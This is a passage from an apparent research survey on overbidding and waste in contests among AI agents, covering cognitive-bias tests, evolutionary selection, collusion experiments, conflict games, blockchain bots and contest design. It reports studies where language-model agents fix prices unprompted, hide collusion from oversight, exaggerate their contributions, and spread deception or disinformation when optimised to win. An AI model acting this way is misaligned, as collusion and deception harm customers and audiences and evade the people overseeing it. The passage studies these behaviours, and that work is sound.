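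Escalation between equals was nearly universal, but the published figures are inconsistent. The average share of the money that went to one of the divisions is reported as 0.462 with a single decision-maker, 0.992 between equals and 0.487 overall. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be close to the midpoint of the first two figures. Those two figures match the escalation rates, which suggests a copying error, so it is unclear how much the agents invested in the failing division. Every pair also faced a failing investment of its own, so there is no comparison with pairs that had invested nothing.

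The executive's story has a similar weakness. The prompt gave the character stock options tied to the failing division, a divorce, a child's college fees and two decades of public support for the division. The stock options give the character a reason to rescue the division whatever it has cost so far. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, not with the same story without the earlier investment, so the result mainly shows that a model can play a stubborn character when a prompt describes one.

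*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* isolates the effect of past spending better. It gave gpt-oss-120B the same decision with and without a sentence about an earlier investment. In people, that sentence raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. In 12 versions of the test, some of which gave the model a personality, the effect was never larger than 1.9 points. However, the scenarios explicitly said that continuing had poor prospects, which made the right answer easier to find.

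Escalation was a relatively weak bias even in older models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models, all now obsolete, for 30 biases, and escalation ranked 21st by average strength. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation and 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier.

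A model that ignores past spending could still be trapped in a dollar auction if it expects that one more small raise will probably win the dollar. If both players expect this every time, the bids keep rising even though neither is trying to recover its losses. The investment experiments don't test for this because they have no rival who can respond to each new payment.

### Where a taste for winning could come from

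Any tendency of models to value winning or a rival's loss could come from their training text, in which people boast, compete and hate to lose. The envy questionnaires show that models can reproduce this language. But models evidently don't adopt every human habit in that text. It is also full of people who keep putting money into failing projects because of what they have already spent, and gpt-oss-120B showed no such tendency.

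Language models may instead have learned from their training text to respond in set ways to particular words. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the wording of the prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. Telling the models the equilibrium did not change their behaviour. Their cooperation depended on the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", which the last version replaced with "Circle" and "Square". Words such as "win", "prize" and "rival" could have a similar effect in a contest. An experimenter could test this by describing the same lottery once as a contest to win and once as a draw that selects a ticket.

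Instructions are the best-documented source of this behavior. Abels and colleagues also gave their models 24 personalities, described in ordinary language. When a description asked only for a larger gap between the players, the estimated q averaged −0.988 in the games, almost exactly the −1 it called for. Milder requests had a weaker effect than intended. For example, a target of −0.5 produced an average of −0.27. Users can therefore largely make an agent competitive by asking, and may also do so unintentionally through careless instructions.

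An instruction can make agents compete harder without mentioning gaps or payoffs. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) told agents in a debate that the losers would be eliminated. The pressure to beat their rivals led them to exaggerate their own contributions, attack each other and use inflammatory language, and it made their answers worse and less reliable. This isn't overbidding, because the agents had no money to spend.

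Training could instil the same preference more permanently. A common way to train agents for two-player games, used in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), is to give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward for winning is the same however much the agent spends to win. In a lottery contest, an agent trained this way would learn to bid its whole endowment, as it would if prompted only to win. Rewarding the difference between the two players' earnings would be less extreme but would still teach enough spite to double the equilibrium bid.

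Some evidence suggests that models trained to win neglect whatever the reward leaves out. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win customers, votes or attention from simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The deception harmed the audience rather than reducing the model's own budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether models trained this way would also overspend.

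Ordinary training by AI companies also seems to change how competitive a model is. Affonso found that the developer predicted a model's cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. Affonso attributes these shifts to training, but developers change many things between versions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. *Coopshift* (2026) tests the effect of training more directly by comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Models cooperate less when they see a longer history of play, and post-training strengthens this effect.

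A player who cares only about money also defects, so less cooperation doesn't show that a model values winning. No published experiment seems to have changed a model's training reward and then measured its bids in a contest. One could train two copies of the same model on identical contests, rewarding one for the francs it keeps and the other for the contests it wins, and then measure what each bids for a prize of zero.

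## When agents meet repeatedly, do they escalate or collude?

Developers can produce agents that overbid without rewarding them for winning. If they rank competing agents by earnings and keep the best, an agent can survive by making its rivals poorer. But agents that meet repeatedly may also learn to bid less. Such collusion costs customers money in a market, but in a wasteful contest it saves resources that the players would otherwise spend against each other.

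### Why selection can favour overbidding

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2004), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests*, worked out how players bid when only relative success counts. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of bidding that no single player can outperform by bidding differently once everyone else has adopted it. In a lottery contest with n players and a prize of v, the stable bid is v/n, so the bids add up to the full value of the prize.

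The ordinary equilibrium isn't stable in this sense. When four players compete for 120 francs and each bids the equilibrium amount of 22.5, each has an expected profit of 7.5. A player who raises their bid to 30 reduces their own expected profit to 6.9 but reduces each rival's to 5.2, and so ranks first.

To find the stable bid, suppose that one player bids x, each of the others bids y, and the total is T. Each franc bid brings back v/T francs on average, so the player's lead over each rival is

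(x − y)(v/T − 1)

When the total bid is below the prize, each franc bid returns more than a franc, so the highest bidder earns most. When the total is above the prize, each franc bid loses money, so the lowest bidder does best. If everyone bids v/n, the total equals the prize. A player who deviates from that bid earns less than the others, because bidding more pushes the total above the prize and bidding less pulls it below. In the example, the stable bid is 30 francs and nobody makes a profit. A player who cuts their bid to 22.5 francs earns 1.5 francs, but the other three earn 2 each.

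The table compares the two predictions for a prize of 120 francs.

| Players | Nash equilibrium bid | Stable bid under selection | Overbidding rate | Total bids at equilibrium | Total bids under selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 100% | 50% of prize | 100% of prize |
| 4 | 22.5 | 30 | 33% | 75% of prize | 100% of prize |
| 9 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 12.5% | 89% of prize | 100% of prize |

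Players with a spite weight of s = 1 would make the same bids, although selection can produce these bids without any spiteful motive. The overbidding rate falls as the group grows, whereas among people it rises. AI agents shaped by this kind of selection would therefore differ from people most in large contests.

Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, extended the result to contests in which players don't know how many rivals will take part. The stable bid is still n/(n − 1) times the Nash bid. They also describe an earlier finding by Leininger that makes the stable bid easier to understand. Self-interested players would choose it if the losers had to pay for the winner's prize. With four players and a prize of 120, each loser would pay 40, so winning instead of losing would be worth 160. The usual formula then gives a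 bid of 3 × 160/16 = 30.

Selection can even make players lose money. When the exponent r in the contest formula is above 1, the stable total bid is r times the prize. With r = 1.5 and a prize of 120 francs, two players would each bid 90 and lose 30 on average. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that people would reach this outcome by copying successful rivals, because they would do better by staying out. A software agent may not be able to stay out, and a developer who looks only at the ranking could keep copying the agent that loses least.

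### Which rankings have this effect?

Applying this theory to AI agents is an inference, but it suggests that how developers compare agents matters. The theory fits best when the agents being ranked are the same few that compete with each other, for example if a developer ran four agents against each other many times and copied the top earner.

The effect largely disappears if the developer ranks 1,000 agents that play in random groups of four. An agent that raises its bid from 22.5 to 30 still hurts its three rivals, but falls behind the many agents it didn't play. Gu and colleagues note that in an infinitely large population, an evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium.

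In a lottery, the bids that selection favours also depend on the number of rounds. After a single round, the top earner is whoever won the draw, provided that nobody bid more than the prize. A developer who keeps only that agent favours high bids regardless of their cost. Removing the lowest earner favours low bids, because that agent is the loser who bid most. The stable bid of v/n applies when the developer averages earnings over many rounds, or when the players share the prize.

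Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, tested selection on 336 students. Groups of four shared a prize of 100 in proportion to their bids, which makes the Nash bid 18.75 and the evolutionarily stable bid 25. After each round, there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one participant. In half the sessions, the lowest earner in that round was replaced, and in the other half the computer chose someone at random. Participants who stayed longer could earn more.

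| | Lowest earner leaves | Random participant leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid, whole experiment | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Average bid after the third replacement | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Standard deviation of bids after the third replacement | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Average profit per round | −0.1 | −3.4 |

Average bids differed significantly only after the third replacement. Selection lowered bids because people were already bidding above 25 without it. Selection should raise bids among agents that start at the Nash equilibrium.

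Newcomers behaved similarly in both versions. Duffy and colleagues used participants' early decisions to predict who would survive under selection, and the predictions were almost the same for the two groups. They conclude that selection mainly changed who remained. Similarly, a developer who discards low-ranked agents without retraining the others changes the population even if no agent learns anything.

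### Agents that learn from their own results

Agents that try to increase their own earnings, without regard to rank, often reach the equilibrium. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) proves that identical players who take turns making their best reply reach it quickly. If one of two players bids 60 for a prize of 120, the other's best reply is 24.9. The best reply to that is 29.8, and the next is almost exactly the equilibrium bid of 30.

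When players have different costs and each simply makes the best reply to the others' bids, the bids may never converge. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) showed in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that bids still converge if players move towards the best reply in small steps, or reply to their rivals' average past bids.

Learning is less reliable when a small advantage in bids greatly improves the odds of winning. *Agentic Markets* (2025) considers two players with r = 2 and a prize of 1, where each bids 0.5 in equilibrium. Some learners that follow the slope of their payoff are generally guaranteed to converge only under a condition called variational stability, and a direct calculation shows that this contest doesn't meet it. Against a rival who bids 0.5, a player who bids less than about 0.15 would lower their payoff by bidding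 slightly more, so a learner that starts there would first move towards zero, away from the equilibrium.

Other algorithms learn to collude. Q-learning keeps updating an estimate of each action's reward and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), two Q-learning bidders settled on low bids in first-price auctions. When both moved to a slightly higher bid, they won as often as before but paid more, so their estimates for that bid fell. They kept no record of past play, so the low bids didn't depend on threats of punishment.

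*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that Q-learning also reached collusive prices in a market game, while two algorithms that minimise regret reached the competitive equilibrium. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by always choosing the best single action. But the paper also shows that minimising regret doesn't by itself prevent collusion. The outcome of repeated play therefore depends on the algorithm's details, and a result for one kind of learner is weak evidence of how a language model would behave when it reads a history of past rounds and reasons about it.

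### Why more players make restraint harder

In a contest, colluding means bidding less. Suppose players competing for 120 francs agree to bid 1 franc each. Any player can make a large one-off gain by breaking the agreement, so it holds only if the players expect to meet again. The simplest threat to deter violations is that after one, everyone returns to the equilibrium bid for good.

With two players, keeping to the agreement earns 59 francs a round. Breaking it earns about 99 francs once and 30 in each later round, so keeping to it is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 58%. That minimum rises to 72% with four players and 83% with nine. Players who know which round is the last have no reason to hold back in it, so they also have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

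Selecting agents by how their earnings rank would make such agreements more fragile. If one of four players breaks the agreement with the most profitable bid, that player earns about 85 francs and the others about 5 each. A developer who copied the top earner after that round would spread the behaviour that broke the agreement.

### Collusion among language models

Experiments on auctions and markets show that language models can coordinate without being told to. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety had models bid in repeated Dutch auctions, where each bidder decides when to accept a payout posted by a platform. The bidders couldn't communicate. Prices were above the competitive level when there were few bidders, and the effect faded as the number of bidders increased. Some models converged on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited patiently, in line with the incentives in Tolety's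 theory.

Collusion is more explicit when models can talk. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated market in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its total profit and an explanation of how to send messages, but no suggestion to coordinate. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns making the best trades. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for anti-competitive conduct. The table shows the share of each model's games that scored at least 7, with models grouped by developer.

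| Developer | Models and their share of games |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 (75%), Grok 3 Mini with high reasoning (30%), Grok 3 without reasoning (19%) |
| DeepSeek | R1 (71%), V3 (26%) |
| OpenAI | o4-mini (62%), o3 (51%), GPT-4o (23%) |
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B (57%) |
| Mistral | Medium 3 (47%) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (39%) |
| Anthropic | Opus 4 (36%) and Sonnet 4 (32%), both without reasoning |

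These rates measure what o3, itself one of the models tested, judged to be collusion, not how far prices rose. In some of the high-scoring games, a seller and a buyer agreed on a price for a trade between them, which can be ordinary bargaining. All 13 models are now more than a year old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a current model, but models from every major developer tried to fix prices.

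Agents' instructions and environment also affect how much they collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages and less under regulatory oversight. When an authority figure pressed them for more profit, they colluded sooner and more strongly, and tended to prioritize meeting that demand over avoiding detection.

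According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the GPT-4 agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and even small changes in wording affected their prices. The survey also notes that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market.

A model that can collude to keep prices high can probably also collude to keep bids low. But sellers who fix prices can check whether a rival has undercut them, while players in a contest may see only who won. Yao and colleagues' agents held their bids down when the prompt advised it, but the trained agents in Ferraz and Houf's experiment rarely reached truces with people. Collusion in markets therefore suggests that language models could avoid waste in a repeated contest, but it doesn't show that they usually would.

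### A game of attack or restraint

Conflict games test whether models hold back when a rival can hurt them. In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, each agent chose in every period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without assigning them numbers. From best to worst, they were attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, both attacking, and staying peaceful while the rival attacked.

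In the basic version, two agents played for an unknown number of periods and couldn't communicate. Each of the other versions changed one feature. Four models played each version 20 times, always against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack. The rates for individual models are calculated from Chupilkin's published averages and differences.

| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Ten periods, known in advance | Public messages |
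|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Public messages reduced the share of games that ended in conflict by 22.5 percentage points. The share of agents that attacked fell proportionally more, from 49% in the basic version to 26% with messages.

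However, the messages themselves probably did not cause most of this fall. Agents could not read a message until the period after a rival sent it, but 33 of the 34 conflicts with messages started in the first period, before any agent had read one, as did 51 of the 52 conflicts without messages. Agents may have attacked less often because they expected their first message to be read later, or because the mention of a message channel made the game seem more cooperative. Chupilkin could separate these explanations by adding a version in which agents write messages that never arrive.

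Agents became more aggressive when a third agent was added, with 62% of them attacking. They also referred more often in their written reasoning to the danger that someone else would strike first. Adding a third agent makes conflict more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one attack is enough to end the game.

When agents knew the game would last ten periods, every game ended in an attack, usually in the first period. Many agents reasoned backwards from the end, as in the textbook argument. Claude Sonnet went from no attacks to an attack in every game, so a model that looks peaceful in one version of a game may not be in another.

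### When agents can buy military power

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) let twenty GPT-5 mini agents invest in conflict. Each agent controlled clean industry, polluting industry and military units, and could use industry to build more of any of them. An agent could attack one neighbour per turn. The larger force won, and each side lost as many military units as the weaker side had. The winner then took industry from the loser, up to the number of military units the winner had left. Polluting industry and large armies also used up a shared environment, and if it was used up completely, every agent lost.

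In each battle, both sides lose the same amount, as in a war of attrition. But armies have other uses, such as deterring attacks, and Bhandary and colleagues did not calculate an equilibrium level of military spending.

In the main runs, agents could see their neighbours' resources. Bhandary and colleagues compared runs with and without a channel where agents could announce planned attacks, honestly or not.

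| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the environment collapsed | 40% | 7% |
| Runs in which several agents survived to the end | 60% | 88% |
| Average share of agents that survived | 65% | 35% |
| Average number of attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

Announcements therefore made total collapse less common but did not make the agents peaceful. Fewer agents survived, even though the group was more likely to. The small rise in attacks may only reflect longer games, since a run stopped when the environment collapsed. The percentages are also consistent with only 15 runs without announcements and 60 with them, in which case the 40% would be just six collapses.

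Letting agents see how truthful their neighbours had been reduced collapses from 13% to zero but barely changed the number of attacks. Telling agents that they were allowed to lie increased attacks from 312–321 per run to about 344. In Chupilkin's game, by contrast, agents attacked less often when they had a message channel. The two games differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that an attack ended Chupilkin's game, while a successful attacker in this one kept playing with more resources.

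The agents were also falsely told in their prompt that the environment could regenerate, so some of their overuse of it was a reasonable response to the information they had. GPT-5 mini is now more than a year old.

### Violent choices and overbidding

In crisis simulations, language models make decisions for countries in a military or diplomatic confrontation. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera and co-authors (2024), which tested models that are now obsolete. Chupilkin writes that these studies often find that models are highly prone to escalate and differ widely from one another. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet in the attack game suggests that newer models still differ widely, although that game is much simpler than a crisis simulation.

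A model that chooses violence hasn't necessarily overbid. Measuring overbidding requires a price for each action, a value for the prize and a calculated equilibrium, but the attack game only ranks outcomes. When its agents know which period is last, the equilibrium is to attack from the start, so equilibrium play would also produce the 100% conflict rate.

Overbidding can also occur without violence. Suppose two countries compete for territory worth 120, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of their total arms spending. In equilibrium, each spends 30. If each spends 60 instead, both have overbid by 100%, even if neither uses its weapons. If one spends 5 on a raid and the other spends nothing, the raider has used force but spent far less than the equilibrium amount. Counting violent choices would make the raider look more aggressive than the countries in the arms race, although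 the arms race wastes 24 times as much.

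## What does this mean for systems in which AI agents compete?

Overbidding matters only in deployments where the losers, as well as the winners, forfeit money, computing power or effort. Much of the competition between AI agents is not a contest in this sense, because an agent that loses forfeits almost nothing.

### Which deployments are contests?

Bidding for work can be a contest, depending on what the bidders submit. An agent that sends a price quotation loses little if the client turns it down. But on crowdsourcing platforms such as Topcoder, workers submit finished software or designs, and the reward goes to the winner. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) models these platforms as Tullock contests. If AI agents replaced these workers, every losing agent would have paid for the computing needed to produce a complete entry.

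Speed races between traders are more like an all-pay auction, because the fastest wins. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examines races to trade on a price difference before it disappears. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. The data, described in NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, cover 43 trading days in 2015 and include the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes in these races total about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, which is not a measure of what firms spend on speed. Firms also use the same fast equipment in many races, so losing one doesn't waste the whole investment.

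Computer security resembles a contest when an attacker and a defender search for the same flaw. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) assumes that each side's chance of finding the flaw in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. If the attacker finds flaws at rate A and the defender at rate D, the attacker finds this one first with probability A/(A + D). This is the Tullock formula with search rates in place of bids.

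*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) concludes that defenders must spend more on AI searches for flaws than attackers do. The argument relies on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. Each attempt cost $12,500, and models kept making progress as their budgets grew. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley) reports that by July 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, and larger budgets still led to more progress. These tests measured only attacks, so they don't show how much protection a defender gets for the same money. Defenders also keep some of the benefit of their spending, because a repaired flaw stays fixed.

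Defenders may waste money competing with each other. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) also models attack and defence as a Tullock contest. If attackers pick the most rewarding target, a company that strengthens its own defences diverts some attacks to other companies. Bono argues that companies will therefore spend too much on private defences and too little on sharing warning signs of attacks, but does not prove this formally for a group of defenders.

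### Measured waste among trading bots

The best measurements of waste come from blockchains, which are public ledgers of transactions. Bots search them for arbitrage opportunities, such as a chance to buy a currency on one exchange and sell it for more on another. The first bot to reach an opportunity takes the profit.

On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, bots usually work out a trade in advance and bid for it in an auction that keeps most losing bids off the ledger. Base and Optimism, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, have no comparable auction. Bots on these networks can't see other users' pending transactions and have only about two seconds between blocks, so they send transactions that search for an opportunity as they run. They pay a fee for each attempt whether or not it finds one, much as they would for a lottery ticket.

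Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, counted the bots' successful and failed attempts from September 2023 to July 2025:

| | Ethereum | Optimism | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 72% | 5% | 2% |
| Bots in profit, counting fees for successful attempts only | 75% | 60% | 82% |
| Bots in profit, counting all fees | 72% | 24% | 28% |

Bots that searched for arbitrage in this speculative way lost a total of about 28 ether (Ethereum's currency) on Base and 31 on Optimism. By Pahari and colleagues' figures, bots that looked for overdue loans to liquidate earned enough to make speculative bots profitable overall, though the paper describes speculative bots in general as unprofitable.

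Arbitrage bots can spend almost the whole prize on fees without making mistakes. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models a market that anyone can enter, where new attempts keep arriving until the expected profit is zero. The bots' total fees then roughly equal the value of the opportunities. If the bots as a group lose a little money, that is close to the model's prediction, so it is weak evidence that they overbid as people do.

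The bots also use capacity that other users need. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* that in early 2025 arbitrage bots used 51% of the computing capacity on Base and 55% on Optimism, but paid less than a quarter of the fees.

Most of these bots appear to be fixed programs, not language models. Pahari and colleagues found that the average speculative arbitrage bot on Optimism reused earlier inputs in 82% of its transactions. The measurements show how much automated competitors can waste under certain rules, but not how a language model would bid.

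### Ten agents and one contract

Suppose ten AI agents compete for a contract worth $1,000, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on proposals. The equilibrium bid is 9 × 1,000/10² = $90. Together the agents spend $900, and each expects a profit of $10. If they overbid by 72%, the median rate for people, each spends $154.80 and the total is $1,548.

| Agents | Equilibrium bid | Total at equilibrium | Total with 72% overbidding |
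|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | $500 | $860 |
| 5 | $160 | $800 | $1,376 |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | $1,548 |
| 100 | $9.90 | $990 | $1,703 |

Replacing ten overbidders with ten perfectly rational agents would save $648, but the agents would still burn 90% of the prize. Two agents that overbid by 72% would waste less than ten that bid perfectly. (The 72% is only an illustration, since people overbid more in large groups.)

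The number of agents that enter a contest depends partly on the cost of entry. With n agents, each expects a profit of v/n² before paying that cost, where v is the prize. If the prize is $1,000 and entry costs $40, up to five agents can enter without expecting a loss, because 1,000/5² = 40. If entry costs 10 cents, up to a hundred can. A company that needs several days of staff time to prepare a proposal will enter few contests, but an agent that can prepare one for a few cents might enter them all. Low entry costs could therefore raise total bids even if each agent bid more carefully than a person.

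Making entry expensive doesn't help if the entry cost is wasted. Five agents that each spend $40 on paperwork and $160 on their bids still use up the full $1,000. It is better for the organiser to charge a fee, if it can use the money. With a $200 fee, only two agents could expect to profit from entering, and between them they would spend $500 on bids and pay the organiser $400.

### Remedies from experiments on people

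A remedy for human error may have no effect on agents that already calculate correctly. The table shows the effect of several remedies on the ten-agent example, where the total without any remedy is $900.

| Remedy | Effect on people | Total bids by ten perfectly rational agents | Known test on language models in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of $50 per agent | Smaller budgets usually lower bids | $500 | None |
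| Budget earned first or released gradually | Lower bids | $900 | None |
| Prize shared in proportion to bids | Mixed | $900 | One, with no lottery for comparison |
| Default bid of $1 | Mixed | $900 | None |
| Communication | Bids close to zero between two sides | $900, or almost nothing if an agreement holds | None |
| Side payments | People often avoid the contest | Zero if all but one agent withdraw | None |
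| Coin flip or random draw | People often avoid the contest | Zero | None |

A tight budget reduces spending even among rational agents. If nine agents bid $50 each, the tenth's best bid would be about $221, so every agent spends its full $50 budget. But an owner could get around the limit by entering several agents under different names, each with its own $50.

Sheremeta describes two other experiments with budgets. In one, participants who had earned their money before the contest bid less than those who received it for free. In the other, participants bid less when they received the money in small portions each period instead of all at once. Earning money may have little effect on a model that can't keep it. Releasing money gradually could still help, because it limits how much an agent can lose through one mistake.

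Sharing the prize leaves the equilibrium bid unchanged, so it would not help agents that already calculate correctly. The one test on language models, by Yao and colleagues, can't show whether it helps agents that miscalculate. Shah and colleagues found that language models and people both make larger errors in the same auction formats, which is some reason to expect that simpler rules would help models in contests too.

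A default bid can backfire. In *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025), 222 people competed in teams of three, each against another team. Each member could bid up to 1,000 tokens a round for a prize worth 1,000 tokens to every member of the winning team. The equilibrium bid was 250 tokens for the whole team. In half the sessions, the bid box already contained a 1, which participants could replace.

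When the teams shared the prize, the default lowered average team spending from 1,466 tokens to 1,176. When one team won everything by lottery, the default raised spending from 1,371 to 1,681, and the share of people who bid all 1,000 tokens rose from 7% to 23%. Sylwestrzak suggests that seeing the low default made people in the lottery more determined to outspend the other team, but the experiment did not test this. The effects may be partly due to chance, because only 8 to 11 pairs of teams played each version. Language models often stay close to numbers in their prompts, so a default could affect them strongly, but it is hard to predict whether it would raise or lower their spending.

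Communication has a much larger effect. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Cason and others in which two contestants, or two competing groups, usually agreed to bid almost nothing once they could talk. AI agents might do the same, since language models have used messages to coordinate prices in simulated markets. But agents that can agree to write shorter proposals can also agree to charge the client more. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found a similar risk when the same agents meet repeatedly.

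With side payments, one player pays another to stay out of the contest. If two agents compete for the $1,000 contract, each expects a profit of $250. If one instead paid the other $400 to withdraw, it would keep $600, and both would be better off. Kimbrough and Sheremeta found that people learned to avoid contests this way even without a binding agreement. But a client that wanted competing offers would be left with one supplier, and new agents might enter just to be paid to leave.

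A coin flip would give each of the two agents an expected $500 at no cost. In experiments by Kimbrough and others, people often chose a coin flip over a contest, even when one player was stronger or the result wasn't binding. But among software agents, a draw that gives every name the same chance favours whoever enters the most names, and it could attract a huge number of entries, as the American lotteries for cellular licences did.

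### Changing what losers pay

Blockchain operators have already tried to reduce waste by charging more for each attempt. Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it four times by late February 2026. Wang and colleagues report that the bots' share of computing fell from 27% to about 10% over this period. Bots used 40% less capacity after the fee was introduced and 55% less after the first increase, but their use rose after each of the next two increases, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities. Other users' activity changed much less.

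A minimum fee reduces wasted computing more than it reduces the bots' spending. In Wang and colleagues' model, when the network has spare capacity, the bots' total use of the network is roughly the value of the opportunities divided by the fee. Doubling the fee therefore halves the number of attempts, but the bots still spend nearly everything they win. More of that money goes to the network's operator, who can use it, and less capacity goes to failed searches.

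Fees work only if competitors can't gain an advantage another way. According to *When Priority Fails* (2025), bots on several networks rarely paid extra for a better place in a block, and on the fastest networks they competed on speed instead.

Ethereum's auctions go further by sparing most losing bidders the cost of a failed transaction. A client who hires AI agents could similarly ask for short outlines and pay one agent to do the full work. Stock exchanges could also remove the reason to race on speed. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

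### A contest designed for buying work

*Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* proposes that blockchains use a Tullock contest to buy computing work, such as running AI models. A buyer that always chooses the cheapest supplier may come to depend on it, and that supplier could then fail or raise its price. In the contest, the buyer sets a budget B. Each supplier makes a bid, receives a share of the work and the budget equal to its share of total bids, and pays its bid to the buyer. A supplier that could do the whole job at a cost of c therefore competes for a prize worth B − c.

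The buyer receives the bids, so they are not wasted. Suppose the budget is $1,000 and ten suppliers could each do the job for $400. Each competes for the $600 difference and bids $54 in equilibrium. The buyer pays the winner $1,000 and collects $540 in bids, so it pays a net $460 for work that costs the supplier $400.

The waste arises when some suppliers have higher costs than others. If two suppliers have costs of $400 and $700, the cheaper one does only two thirds of the work. The job then costs them $500, instead of the $400 it would cost if the cheaper one did it all, and the buyer pays $800. Raising the budget to $4,000 spreads the work almost evenly (52% to 48%), but the buyer then pays about $2,280.

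An owner gains nothing in this contest by posing as several bidders. If the other bids stay the same, three bids of $18 cost the same as one bid of $54 and earn the same share of the work. The paper's two alternative designs lack this protection because they divide the work according to the prices suppliers quote, so an owner can enter the same price under many names and collect a share for each.

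The protection depends on the exponent r in the contest formula being 1. At r = 0.5, an owner who split one bid into four equal parts would double its weight in the formula without bidding more in total. Even at r = 1, the proof covers only a single owner using several names, not separate owners who agree to bid low.

Suppliers can also lose money if they misjudge their rivals. In the example with ten suppliers, one that bids the equilibrium $54 loses about $18 if the other nine overbid by 72%. One of the alternative designs avoids this by paying suppliers the price they quote, so a supplier can't lose money if it never quotes less than its cost. The buyer must then choose between protecting suppliers from losses and protecting itself from false identities.

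### When competition is worth its cost

Some contests produce useful work as well as a winner. Sheremeta notes that society may want more spending in research and patent races because other people benefit from the discoveries. Losing entries can be useful too. Thach and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning competition, where the client can combine several entries into a better system than any one of them.

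Suppose a working solution is worth $5,000 to a client, and each attempt costs $90 and has a 30% chance of success. A single attempt is worth $1,410 on average after its cost. Ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one solution, so together they are worth about $3,960 on average after their $900 cost. The client therefore benefits from spending that looks wasteful from the agents' point of view.

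The gain depends on the attempts being different. Copies of one language model tend to give more similar answers than different people do. If all ten agents succeed or fail together, the chance of a solution stays at 30%, and the ten attempts are worth $600 after costs, less than a single attempt is worth.
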